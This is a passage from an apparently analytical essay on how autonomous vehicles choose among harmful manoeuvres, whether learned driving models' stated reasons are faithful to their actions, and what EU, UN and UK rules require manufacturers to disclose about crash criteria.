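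Geisslinger's planner also has a switch. If no path is within the cap, it ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk. This changes much less than the switch at certainty, because the planner measures risk to people both before and after the switch. In the example of the pedestrian and the barrier, with a cap of 1 unit of total expected harm, braking in the lane is within the cap up to a 2% chance of hitting the pedestrian. Above 2%, both options exceed the cap, so the car compares only their expected harm. It stays in its lane up to 4% and steers into the barrier above that, whether the chance is 99% or 100%.

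### Duties as constraints and goals as costs

*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) takes a different approach, which *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton et al., 2017) develops further. Engineers often write a car's goals as costs, or negative rewards, and have a program minimise the total. Gerdes and Thornton compare this to consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes.

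Gerdes and Thornton prefer to treat avoiding collisions as a *constraint*, a condition that every permitted path must satisfy, much as a duty rules out certain acts whatever their benefits. The car then looks for the smoothest path among those that hit nobody. An alternative is to give hitting a pedestrian a penalty a million times larger than the penalty for turning the wheel. Gerdes and Thornton object that such extreme numbers can make the car's commands erratic, and that weighing collisions against other goals obscures how important it is to avoid them.

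In these terms, a dilemma situation is a problem with no solution, because no path satisfies every constraint. The usual remedy is a *soft constraint*, which must be met if any path can meet it and otherwise becomes a very large penalty. Gerdes and Thornton rank three: the car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist, should not hit another vehicle unless that is the only way to obey the first rule, and should not hit anything else unless that is the only way to obey the first two.

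They would treat traffic laws more flexibly. A car that may never cross a lane boundary stays stuck behind an obstacle, but if crossing only carries a penalty, the car can go round when the other lane is clear.

To apply these rules, a car only has to identify the type of each object, which suits current sensors better than forecasting injuries. But the rules don't account for severity, so a car would hit another vehicle head-on to avoid nudging a cyclist at walking pace. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the outcomes won't always be the best and think society might tolerate this in return for clarity.

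A high penalty for hitting pedestrians also doesn't guarantee that the car will always put them before vehicles. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for each metre by which the car's path overlaps a pedestrian and 100 for each metre by which it overlaps another vehicle. Clipping a pedestrian by 5 centimetres then adds a penalty of 50, while running a full metre into a vehicle adds 100, so the car clips the pedestrian. To always put pedestrians first, the program would have to compare the overlaps lexicographically, using the overlap with vehicles only to choose between paths that overlap pedestrians equally.

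### Deriving the rule from existing legal duties

D'Amato, Gerdes and colleagues base their ranking on American law. They regard the law of the road as a social contract and infer that a car that meets its legal duties has met its ethical ones. The car must first keep its duty of care to every road user, then avoid harm, and then follow the traffic code. It may break the code only to prevent an imminent collision or make it less severe, and only if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, obeying the code would do more harm, and breaking the code wouldn't breach the duty owed to anyone else.

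These conditions follow the necessity defence, which can excuse someone who breaks the law to avoid a greater harm. In a 1987 case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that a citizen cannot be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

D'Amato and colleagues program the ranking by drawing three zones around the car. The outer zone is for the passengers' comfort. The middle one marks the smallest distance from others that counts as reasonable care at the current speed and on the current road surface. The inner one marks a collision, with a margin for sensor error. If someone enters the middle zone, the car tries to restore the distance, but it must not bring anyone else into the zone.

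For example, a pedestrian steps into a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line and avoids her. If a vehicle is coming, the car brakes as hard as it can in its own lane and hits her, without comparing her injuries with those a swerve might cause.

This is easy to explain, since the car never endangers one person to save another who is already in danger. It can also cause great harm. Because the middle zone is larger than the inner one, the car would have to hit the pedestrian even if it could pass the oncoming vehicle without touching it. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an oversized zone rules out useful escape routes. The zone covers objects as well as people, so in the tunnel problem the car would presumably stay in its lane and kill the child.

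D'Amato and colleagues believe their principles resolve dilemma situations cleanly, but the principles don't determine which of two pedestrians the car should hit if both step out together and have already breached the zone. Henry Prakken, whose work they discuss, doubts that cars need to consider ethical dilemmas at all, because traffic law and ethics embody the same values. That may be true of most conflicts, but neither Section 1e nor the American duty of care determines which pedestrian to hit, so the car needs a further rule, such as minimising expected harm.

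### Scoring manoeuvres by people's reasons

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) examines an everyday conflict. A car is behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, the opposite lane is empty, and double yellow lines prohibit overtaking. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car behind her for long. The researchers use a separate formula for each person to score a path from 0 to 1 at every moment. They average each person's scores over the path and combine the averages in a weighted sum.

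With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap ranked best of the four paths, and staying behind ranked worst. Small changes in the weights could change which path ranked best.

The formulas help explain this odd result. The policymaker's score is e^(−0.2d) when the car is d metres over the line. If the car spends 3 seconds of an 18-second trip 2 metres over it, the average is still 0.95, so breaking the law barely lowers the score. The cyclist's safety score falls in a similar way once the car is closer than a set distance. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, by the same researchers, sets this distance at 8 metres. The score is then 0.25 when the car passes at 1 metre and 0.30 at 2 metres, although most cyclists would care much more about the extra metre than this small difference suggests.

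Suryana and colleagues also multiply each total by a balance factor, which falls to zero if anyone's reasons have no weight. The factor depends only on the weights, so it changes all four totals in the same proportion and can't affect the choice of path. It can only discourage designers from choosing lopsided weights.

The supervision framework uses such scores to trigger a search for a new path. In its simulation, the car followed the cyclist for 11.5 seconds, until the driver's score dropped below 0.7. The planner then lowered the penalty for crossing the line, and the car overtook, finishing the trip in 18 seconds instead of 35. The company could truthfully say that the car looked for a new path because the driver had waited too long, but the planner used a separate cost function to choose that path.

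When Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts about a similar case, the experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic code, which seems closer to a ranking than to equal weights. Suryana's Delft thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, concludes that people's reasons depend on context and don't work as fixed values or isolated cost terms. It also reports, from simulator experiments, that driving data can partly show whether a car responds to people's reasons, but not who is responsible for what the car does.

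### Whether a weighted sum explains a decision

According to Suryana and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised planners such as Geisslinger's for a lack of transparency, including about how designers select the principles and resolve conflicts between them. This is partly unfair, because the formula does resolve conflicts and anyone can check the result. In the lorry example with γ = 5, the company could truthfully tell a lay person that the car passed close to the cyclist because a crash with the lorry might have been worse, and that this outweighed the unequal risk. A lay person could follow that explanation. But if the cyclist asked why, the company could only point to its choice of γ, and with γ = 10 it would have had to defend the opposite decision.

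When principles are ranked in a strict order, the explanation for a decision is the highest-ranked principle on which the options differ, and lower-ranked principles have no effect. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) gives an example in which the system must protect either Roger, who is driving, or Pongo, a dog. If driving software replaces Roger, the priorities favour Pongo instead, and anyone can see that this is because the software is property and the dog is alive.

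An order of principles is also easier to debate than a set of weights. Three principles can be put in only six orders, and a parliament could consider each order, but the weights can take infinitely many values.

But as with any lexicographic order, tiny differences can decide the outcome. If average risk came first in the lorry example, the car would pass close to the cyclist for an advantage of 0.0005. Designers therefore need the margin suggested earlier for treating harms as equal. The paper about Roger and Pongo also allows principles to have equal rank, so designers need a way to settle conflicts between them.

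A cap on risk combines the two methods fairly well. Below the cap, a weighted sum can balance small risks against comfort and time, and nobody is likely to need an explanation for each lane change. Above it, avoiding harm to people comes first and convenience doesn't count. With such a cap, dilemmas don't need a procedure that starts only when a crash is certain, but the car still needs a stated rule for choosing among manoeuvres that all exceed the cap.

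The value of the cap is an ethical choice, because it limits how much danger the car may put people in to save its passenger time. Geisslinger and colleagues leave that choice to public agreement. They suggest the safety level of today's human drivers as a first indication, but expect people to demand considerably more safety from a machine.

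## Whether learned driving systems can give their reasons

The planners by de Moura, Geisslinger and D'Amato all have a step that compares manoeuvres, where engineers can put an explicit rule. Many newer driving systems have no such step. In *end-to-end driving*, one neural network, or several trained together, turns sensor data directly into a path for the car to follow.

An older, modular driving system has separate programs for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers decide what passes between them. If the car hits a cyclist, they can check whether she was on the list of objects that the planner received. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that removing these hand-made interfaces lets engineers improve the whole system at once from large amounts of driving data. It also concedes that these end-to-end systems remain fragile in rare, dangerous situations, where they have few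 examples to learn from.

Nobody can read a decision criterion off such a network, because training does not require it to learn one. In imitation learning, a training program compares the network's path with a human driver's and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. This calculation does not include harm. If a driver in the recordings swerved left around a dog, the network may learn to reproduce the swerve by reacting to the dog, the empty lane on the left or some accidental feature of the scene.

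Whether a car is in a dilemma depends on what it predicts for every manoeuvre, but a network that outputs a single path may not have compared that path with any others. After a crash, engineers might be unable to establish whether the car had predicted a dilemma, let alone why it took the path it did.

### Making the explanation part of the decision

A company could leave the network as it is and train a second program to describe what the car does, but the descriptions may be unfaithful, as discussed earlier. Alternatively, engineers can make the network produce a readable output first and calculate the car's path from it. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) notes that most earlier driving research used written reasoning as an auxiliary explanation rather than as a separate step that controls the car.

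Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional took the second approach without using sentences in their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), published in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert a module into the middle of an existing learned planner. The early part of the planner condenses the sensor data into a summary that only a computer can use. The module translates this summary into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", which the last part of the planner must use to choose the path. The passenger or safety driver sees the same concepts on a display.

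The researchers trained the module on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, so the car would drive about as well as before. Motional's Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the wrapped planner performed within 1% of leading driving algorithms. However, the explanations are faithful to the wrapped planner, not necessarily to the original. If a company used the original planner to drive and the wrapped one only to explain, it would again be relying on a second program's account.

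In one test, a car with an experimental planner kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The planner had wrongly inferred one from patterns in its training data.

In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver thought the planner had taken her into account. CW-Net's concepts showed that it hadn't. The planner had chosen a path that would have hit her, and a separate emergency system braked when the car came too close. MIT News attributes this to a model that wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. Tomov writes that the vehicle as a whole did detect her but the experimental planner didn't base its decisions on her. On either account, "the car stopped because it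 saw a cyclist" would have been a convincing but misleading explanation. The safety driver became more careful after learning what had happened.

The researchers also ran larger online studies, in which people without special training watched simulations of real driving situations from Las Vegas. Participants predicted the car's behaviour significantly better when they had the explanations. This is good evidence that the concepts are useful, but an explanation can help users without being faithful, as the unfaithful highlights described by Jacovi and Goldberg show. The argument that CW-Net's explanations are faithful depends on how the researchers built the planner.

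Even in that case, the explanation could be incomplete if the last part of the planner receives a probability for each concept, because the exact number could carry information that its label doesn't cover. Training might make "close to cyclist" slightly more probable on wet roads because this helps the car brake earlier. The display would then show the cyclist, which did affect the path, but leave out the wet road. Engineers could look for this by changing one concept at a time and checking whether the car responds as the label suggests.

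CW-Net explains what a planner has registered on the road much better than it explains a choice between people. Suppose the display showed "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", and the car then hit the cyclist to avoid the vehicle. The cyclist's family would learn that the planner had registered both, but not why it avoided the vehicle instead of her, because the last part of the planner learned from data how to combine the concepts. Adding a concept such as "severe harm to passenger" would show that the planner had included this harm, but would not provide a rule for weighing it against the harm to the cyclist. The wrapped planner is therefore no clearer as a criterion for dilemmas than the neural network with public weights, and nobody can learn beforehand whom it will spare.

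### Driving models that write out their reasoning

Other engineers want the car to put its reasons into sentences. Alpamayo-R1 is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes in images and produces both text and movement. It takes images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, writes a short "chain of causation" such as "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then generates a path for about the next six seconds. The whole process took 99 milliseconds in NVIDIA's road tests.

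NVIDIA found three faults in the explanations that earlier projects had used for training. Some were vague, using phrases like "be cautious" without naming an action, some cited irrelevant things like sunny weather, and some referred to events that happened after the decision. NVIDIA's annotators therefore mark when the decision is made, record only causes visible by then, and choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list of fifteen.

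The list includes following a vehicle, yielding, changing lanes and moving over slightly to pass an obstacle, but not choosing which of two people to hit. A model that learned its vocabulary from this list might describe a swerve towards a pedestrian as "Nudge right to clear the stopped truck". This description could be true but omit the most important fact, that the car steered towards a person.

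Even if a system writes its reasoning first, that text may not determine the path. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the path depends on everything that comes before it, including the images and the car's past motion. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the component that generates the path has access to the language model's stored calculations for the images, motion and instructions, as well as for the written reasoning. It can therefore generate the path from the images while making little use of the text.

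Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether this happens. They paused each of four models after it had written its reasoning, edited the text, and let the model generate a path from the edited version. Some edits reversed the stated decision, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and others deleted the text.

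A model might react to any change of wording, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = shift caused by the edit − shift caused by a paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blanked out the cameras. The test scenes came from two collections of real driving, DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV.

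| Model and scenes | Text deleted (m) | Decision rewritten (m) | Cameras blanked (m) | Path went in the stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

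Rewriting the decision affected Alpamayo-1.5 most, but it still moved that model's path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. It moved ORION's path no more than a paraphrase did. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning had almost no effect, so the model doesn't seem to need true reasoning to plan its path, even though false reasoning can change that path.

A car's written reasoning sometimes should have little effect on its driving. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path ahead is clear", the car should still stop if its cameras detect a pedestrian. But if the car would stop regardless of the text, the text didn't cause the stop, so the company can't use it to explain why the car stopped.

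The last column of the table compares what each unaltered model wrote with what it did. AutoVLA's path matched its stated decision in more than nine out of ten DriveLM cases, although rewriting that decision hardly changed the path. Perhaps the two usually match because the images shape both. An investigator who only checked the text against the car's movements would have judged the text faithful.

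The direction given in the Alpamayo models' text matched their path no more often than chance. This result may overstate the problem, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, while NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary shift. On a left bend, a car that nudged right around a truck could still finish further left than it started. However, Manalu and colleagues also found individual cases where the text and path contradicted each other.

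They then tried the faithfulness test suggested earlier for a car that supposedly swerved because of a cyclist. They edited the camera images to remove the object a model had cited, then ran the model again. The new explanation no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the text responds to the scene. But the path didn't always change with the text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed roughly the same.

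*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion by comparing models trained with and without different kinds of information. Planning stayed strong when the researchers left out the written reasoning, but got worse when they left out the text description of the car's situation supplied in advance. They concluded that the models use this description as a shortcut and that the reasoning is a plausible by-product.

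### Rewarding consistency, and reasoning about people the car doesn't hit

Engineers can train a model to keep its text and actions consistent. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved this consistency by 37% in Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues state that Alpamayo-1.5 had this training but the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested did not. Several kinds of edit affected Alpamayo-1.5 more strongly, so the training may have made the content of the reasoning matter more, though it didn't improve the match between stated and actual direction.

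Free-form sentences are hard for a program to check. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) instead has the model fill in fixed fields, which make contradictions easier to detect, and rewards it when the fields agree with the final action. But a model can also earn this reward by choosing an action first and filling in the fields to match, so agreement alone doesn't show that the reasons came first.

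A dilemma also requires reasoning about what the car didn't do. If it stays in its lane and hits a child, the explanation may be that swerving would have hit a woman on the pavement. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this sort of reasoning in everyday scenes. It classes an object as *active* if removing it would have changed what the car was doing, *dormant* if it isn't affecting the car but could within half a second, and a *distractor* otherwise. At a green light, the light is active, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant and a parked car off to the side is a distractor.

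The researchers put 7,285 questions about such scenes to ten driving models and three general ones. Most questions had two possible answers and the rest had four, so guessing would get about 46% right. The best model scored 70.6%, and four scored below chance. Training a general model to drive made it 2 to 34 percentage points worse at these questions. The researchers also asked for the path the car would have taken if the scene had been different, and found no correlation between answering correctly and planning well. They built the questions and reference paths with another language model's help and then had people review them. The answer key may therefore contain mistakes, but it would take many to explain scores this low.

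NVIDIA (2026) has since launched Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger model with 32 billion parameters, which may do better. NVIDIA presents Alpamayo as a "teacher" from which companies can train smaller models for their cars. Companies would have to test these smaller models separately, because the reasons the larger model gives may not be the ones that determine how a smaller model drives.

Even if the sentences a model generates always determined the car's path, they wouldn't amount to a well-known criterion. The model might generate "protect the child" in one crash and "avoid the oncoming lorry" in the next. Each family would get an explanation, but nobody could have found out beforehand when the model would prioritise the child.

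### Asking a language model whom to spare

A language model could instead supply the moral judgements. In a study published in 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all since replaced by newer models, on Moral Machine cases. Like the choices of human visitors to the Moral Machine website, the models' choices broadly favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. The models' preferences tended to be more extreme than people's, and those of PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed most from people's.

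These are average preferences, but a criterion has to settle individual cases. Suppose a model spares the larger group in 90 out of 100 cases. The company would need to know why it chose differently in the other ten. The model may have given weight to the victims' ages, or it may have tended to pick whichever option came first. To find out, researchers would have to repeat each case with the options in reverse order, with different wording and in other languages, and then change one fact at a time. If the answer depended on the order of the options, the choice would be arbitrary and could not serve as a criterion.

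*More Than Meets the Eye?* reports that when GPT-4o was given false text along with a driving scene, it described the scene correctly but planned a path that fitted the false text. In a crash, the wording a program uses to describe the situation to the language model might therefore influence the car's choice as much as the model's apparent values do.

If the answers did prove stable, a company could publish the pattern as a rule and apply that rule directly. The language model would then have helped to draft a rule that people could debate before any car used it. Otherwise, the company could change whom its cars hit by installing a new version of the model, possibly without realising it.

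### Learning a theory of reasons

People's feedback can also train a system whose principles stay readable. In her master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) builds what she calls a reason-based artificial moral agent. The agent learns its task by reinforcement learning, but a separate module works out its moral obligations from explicit rules.

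Her example is a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People walk about, and some fall into the river, where they will drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot can also push someone in by colliding with her on the bridge. Its theory might come to contain two *default rules*, which hold unless a stronger one overrides them:

- If there is a person in the water, rescue her.
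- If there is a person on the bridge, do not push her off.

An ordering of the rules settles conflicts between them. The idea comes from the philosopher John Horty's formal account of how reasons support obligations.

The robot starts without these rules and learns them from a *moral judge*, which could be a group of people with a stake in how it behaves. If the robot carries on with its delivery while someone drowns, the judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds that rule to its theory. If it later can't obey both rules, the judge tells it which should come first. Other components then carry out the obligations. One blocks any action that would push someone off the bridge, and a neural network learns how to perform a rescue.

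Mbrice and colleagues also trained their program on people's judgements, but those judgements changed a large set of scores that nobody could interpret. In Dargasz's approach, a correction changes a line that anyone can read and dispute. For example, Dargasz considers it arguably sound for the robot to push someone off the bridge to save a person from drowning. But the person it pushes will also drown unless the robot saves them too, so many people would want to reverse the ordering that permits the push, and they can see exactly which line to change.

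In the tunnel problem, a car might have one rule against hitting the child and another against killing the passenger, with the first ranked higher. It would swerve, and the company could explain why in a sentence. The car's criterion for deciding is clear wherever the ranking covers the conflict, and it is publicly known if the company publishes the current rules and their ranking. If cars kept learning after they were sold, the published version could soon be out of date.

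The approach cannot yet handle real crashes. Its rules respond to facts that are either true or false, and Dargasz lists as a weakness that it neglects consequences and their probabilities. It therefore has the same trouble with uncertain outcomes as Singh's theorem prover. A rule against hitting pedestrians also does not determine what to do when there is a pedestrian on each side. In the experiments, the moral judge that gave the robot feedback was a program with its own rules. The experiments show that the robot can recover principles from consistent feedback, but real people may give feedback that no set of principles fits.

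### Finding the cause after a crash

The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* describes a method by Khen Elimelech and colleagues at King's College London that starts from a crash and works backwards. The method is based on *actual causality*, which concerns what caused one particular event. Failure statistics can show that a car often brakes late in rain, but not whether rain caused a particular crash.

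The basic test is to change an earlier event and ask whether the crash would still have happened. Sometimes a single change isn't enough. Suppose a car brakes only if both its camera and its laser scanner detect a pedestrian, and both miss her. Correcting the camera alone wouldn't have prevented the crash, and neither would correcting the scanner alone. Philosophers and computer scientists who work on causation often handle this by giving each event a degree of responsibility,

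responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other events that would have to change before this one made a difference. The camera and the scanner each get 1/2. An event that would have prevented the crash by itself gets 1.

A car makes many observations and decisions, and the important one may have come long before the collision, so testing every combination would take too long. The King's College researchers use responsibility to guide the search towards the events that best explain the failure. They report that this takes orders of magnitude less computation than a baseline method. They had previously worked on finding rare scenarios that make a driving system crash, and the new method explains such crashes.

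Investigators could learn how a car came to face a dilemma by asking what would have happened if something had been different. They might find that the car could have stopped in time if it had recognised a pedestrian two seconds earlier. Engineers would then know what to fix, and the finding might matter to a court. But investigators need a good simulation of both the car and the people around it to answer such questions.

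A cause also differs from a reason for a choice. The search might establish that the car would have spared a cyclist if the other lane had been empty. That finding is useful and probably faithful, but it doesn't show whether the car's designers thought the people in the other lane should come first, or whether they had considered the question at all. The method works without a stated criterion and can't supply one. The public also can't use it to learn anything about a crash that hasn't happened yet.

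### A stated rule above a learned driver

The most promising way to explain the choice itself is still to let a learned system do the ordinary driving and have a stated rule choose the manoeuvre when every available one exceeds the cap on risk. But a rule such as minimising total expected harm only chooses among the manoeuvres that other software generates.

An ethical decision rule needs a list of road users and several possible paths, with a forecast of the harm from each path. An end-to-end driving network may provide none of these, and engineers would then have to add programs that do. Those programs would probably be neural networks too, and they might disagree with the driving network about what is on the road.

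A perception error like the imaginary stopped vehicle can lead a car to cause harm even when it applies its rule correctly. Suppose the road ahead is empty, but the car's perception software reports a stopped vehicle there. The predicted harm is 4 units for going straight on and 2 for swerving, which would knock over a cyclist. The rule correctly picks the lower number, so the car injures the cyclist when it could have driven on safely. As with the pedestrian mistaken for a litter bin, the family would need to know about the error as well as the rule. A display like CW-Net's or a causal search might uncover the error.

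An emergency system could also override the rule's choice. In the cyclist test, the emergency brakes stopped the car after its planner had chosen a path that would have hit her. That prevented a collision, but in a dilemma, such a system could brake in a straight line and cancel a swerve that the rule had selected. The company would have to decide which system takes priority and record which one controlled the car at each moment. Otherwise it might attribute a crash to a rule that had no part in it.

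## What law and standards require manufacturers to disclose

The law where a company sells its car determines whether the company must record why the car chose a manoeuvre, who may see that record, and whether the company must disclose its criterion for unavoidable collisions. Vehicle-safety law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States does not require manufacturers to publish this criterion, though EU authorities can learn a good deal about it.

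### The EU's rules on whom a car may protect

In the EU, a manufacturer needs a national authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a predefined route or park themselves. Until recently, manufacturers could register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h.

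Three provisions from 2022 concern emergencies and are unchanged by the amendment. If every alternative puts a human life at risk, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics. It must not rank the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside. Its strategy should also take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

The first provision resembles Germany's section 1e and excludes rankings by age, such as the example from Evans and colleagues. The second rules out cars that always put their passengers first, the kind that participants in surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues preferred to buy. But it would still allow a manufacturer to program a car to always sacrifice its passengers.

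The third provision may conflict with the first if a car uses age to predict injuries. The same difficulty arises under the German ban. A car that distinguished only between pedestrians, cyclists and people in vehicles would avoid it.

Like section 1e, these provisions leave open which of two pedestrians a car should hit.

### Collisions that the EU rules expect

The regulation assumes that some collisions are unavoidable, contrary to Twohig's view that an autonomous car never reacts too late. When someone moves into the car's path, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is above a minimum. The published values follow the formula

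minimum time = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the speed at which the car is closing in, β is its maximum braking, ρ is the delay before it starts to brake and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with β = 6, ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, the minimum is 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres.

Below the minimum, the car may switch from avoiding the collision to making it less severe, but only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this makes both the occupants and other road users safer. The regulation's example is braking instead of another manoeuvre. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

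The manufacturer therefore has to give the authority some account of what its cars do in unavoidable collisions. But the required demonstration fits cases where one strategy is safer for everybody, unlike the tunnel problem, where whatever makes the child safer endangers the passenger.

The regulation also suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. This target concerns only the number of deaths, so two cars could both meet it while making opposite choices about who dies.

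### What the authority sees

The manufacturer's documentation has three parts. A brief information document becomes part of the approval. A fuller package goes to the authority, which must keep it for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps the third part, which contains confidential analysis, but must let the authority inspect it.

In the package for the authority, the manufacturer has to explain the car's *control strategies*, which the regulation defines to include the car's response to an imminent collision. A manufacturer with a stated rule for dilemmas would therefore have to explain that rule. The package must also list every input variable and how each one affects the car's behaviour. This list resembles the list of permitted facts suggested earlier, and it could show whether a program uses someone's height. It would show much less about an end-to-end network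 whose main input is a camera image, because the network might extract height from the image even if height is not a listed input.

The analysis of how the car decides on emergency manoeuvres is in the confidential part. Inspectors spot-check whether the safety argument is understandable and logical, so they can ask the manufacturer to clarify an obscure rule. But the regulation doesn't require an explanation that a lay person could follow.

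Owners receive an operating manual with a functional description of the system. The manual must cover safe operation, maintenance and what to do if something fails, but it doesn't have to include the system's criterion for dilemmas. The regulation gives pedestrians no right to any of these documents.

### Why a record of braking is not a record of reasons

An *event data recorder* stores data from just before and during a crash, such as the car's speed, braking, steering and accelerator use, and whether people wore seat belts. Investigators can use these data to work out how fast the car was going and when it began to brake, and if a person was driving, they can then ask the driver why.

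The EU regulation requires a second record for automated driving. The system must log events such as the start of an emergency operation, a deliberate lane crossing and a detected collision. Each entry includes the position, the time, the software version and, "as appropriate", a reason for the event. After a crash, investigators must be able to retrieve at least the last 30 seconds of entries.

This reason may explain very little. Suppose, in an invented case, the log reads:

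- 14:03:10, emergency operation starts, obstacle ahead
- 14:03:11, deliberate lane crossing starts, obstacle ahead
- 14:03:12, collision detected

The car swerved around one pedestrian and hit another. The log is consistent with a rule that minimises total expected harm, but also with a coin toss or a network that learned to swerve left. "Obstacle ahead" explains why the car had to react but doesn't explain why it hit one pedestrian rather than the other.

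The recorded times are also imprecise. The regulation allows an error of one second either way, and a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in one second. The log's record of the software version is more useful, because engineers could run the same program again. But they would also need the sensor data or the planner's predictions, and the required log includes neither.

A record of the reasons for a planner's decision wouldn't have to be large. The planner of de Moura and colleagues compares fifteen actions, so with four road users it would need to store 60 expected harms for each decision, along with the rule it applied and the result of any random draw. Such a record is harder to produce for a learned planner, which may not calculate these numbers.

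### The new UN regulation

The United Nations adopted worldwide rules for automated driving in June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they come in two forms. The UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan. The global technical regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own laws.

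The UN Regulation, which will be No. 185, will not be in force by the end of 2026. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and countries have six months to object to it (United Nations, 2026). An official told AFP that they expected it to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

Under these rules, a manufacturer must write a *safety case*, a set of claims about the car's safety with arguments and evidence for each. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on pass/fail tests.

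A safety case would be a natural place to state and defend a crash criterion, though here too the reader is an authority, not the public. Inside Global Tech's list of the main technical requirements includes avoiding collisions and obeying traffic laws, but no rule for choosing whom to hit when a collision is unavoidable.

UN News (2026) reports that cars must also record safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight. The data could help an investigator, but the same limits apply as in the EU unless the records include the manoeuvres the car rejected.

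### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping and transparency for high-risk systems, but it largely exempts products covered by certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle approval. For vehicles, the Act instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing future rules. These duties will therefore apply to manufacturers only if the Commission includes them in those rules.

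The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. This right covers only systems on a separate list, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the family of someone hit by an autonomous vehicle can't use it to find out why the vehicle swerved.

### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a *statement of safety principles*, which it will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must consult on the statement and put it before Parliament.

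The public will be able to read the government's test, but not necessarily any manufacturer's criterion for dilemmas. Comparing a vehicle with careful human drivers doesn't provide such a criterion, because a careful driver in the tunnel case might make either choice. Ministers could use the statement to set principles for dilemmas, but the Act doesn't require them to.

The Act also provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents and demand information. Their job is to reduce future risks, not to establish blame, so a family might learn what went wrong without learning who is liable. The government has planned to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

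### The United States

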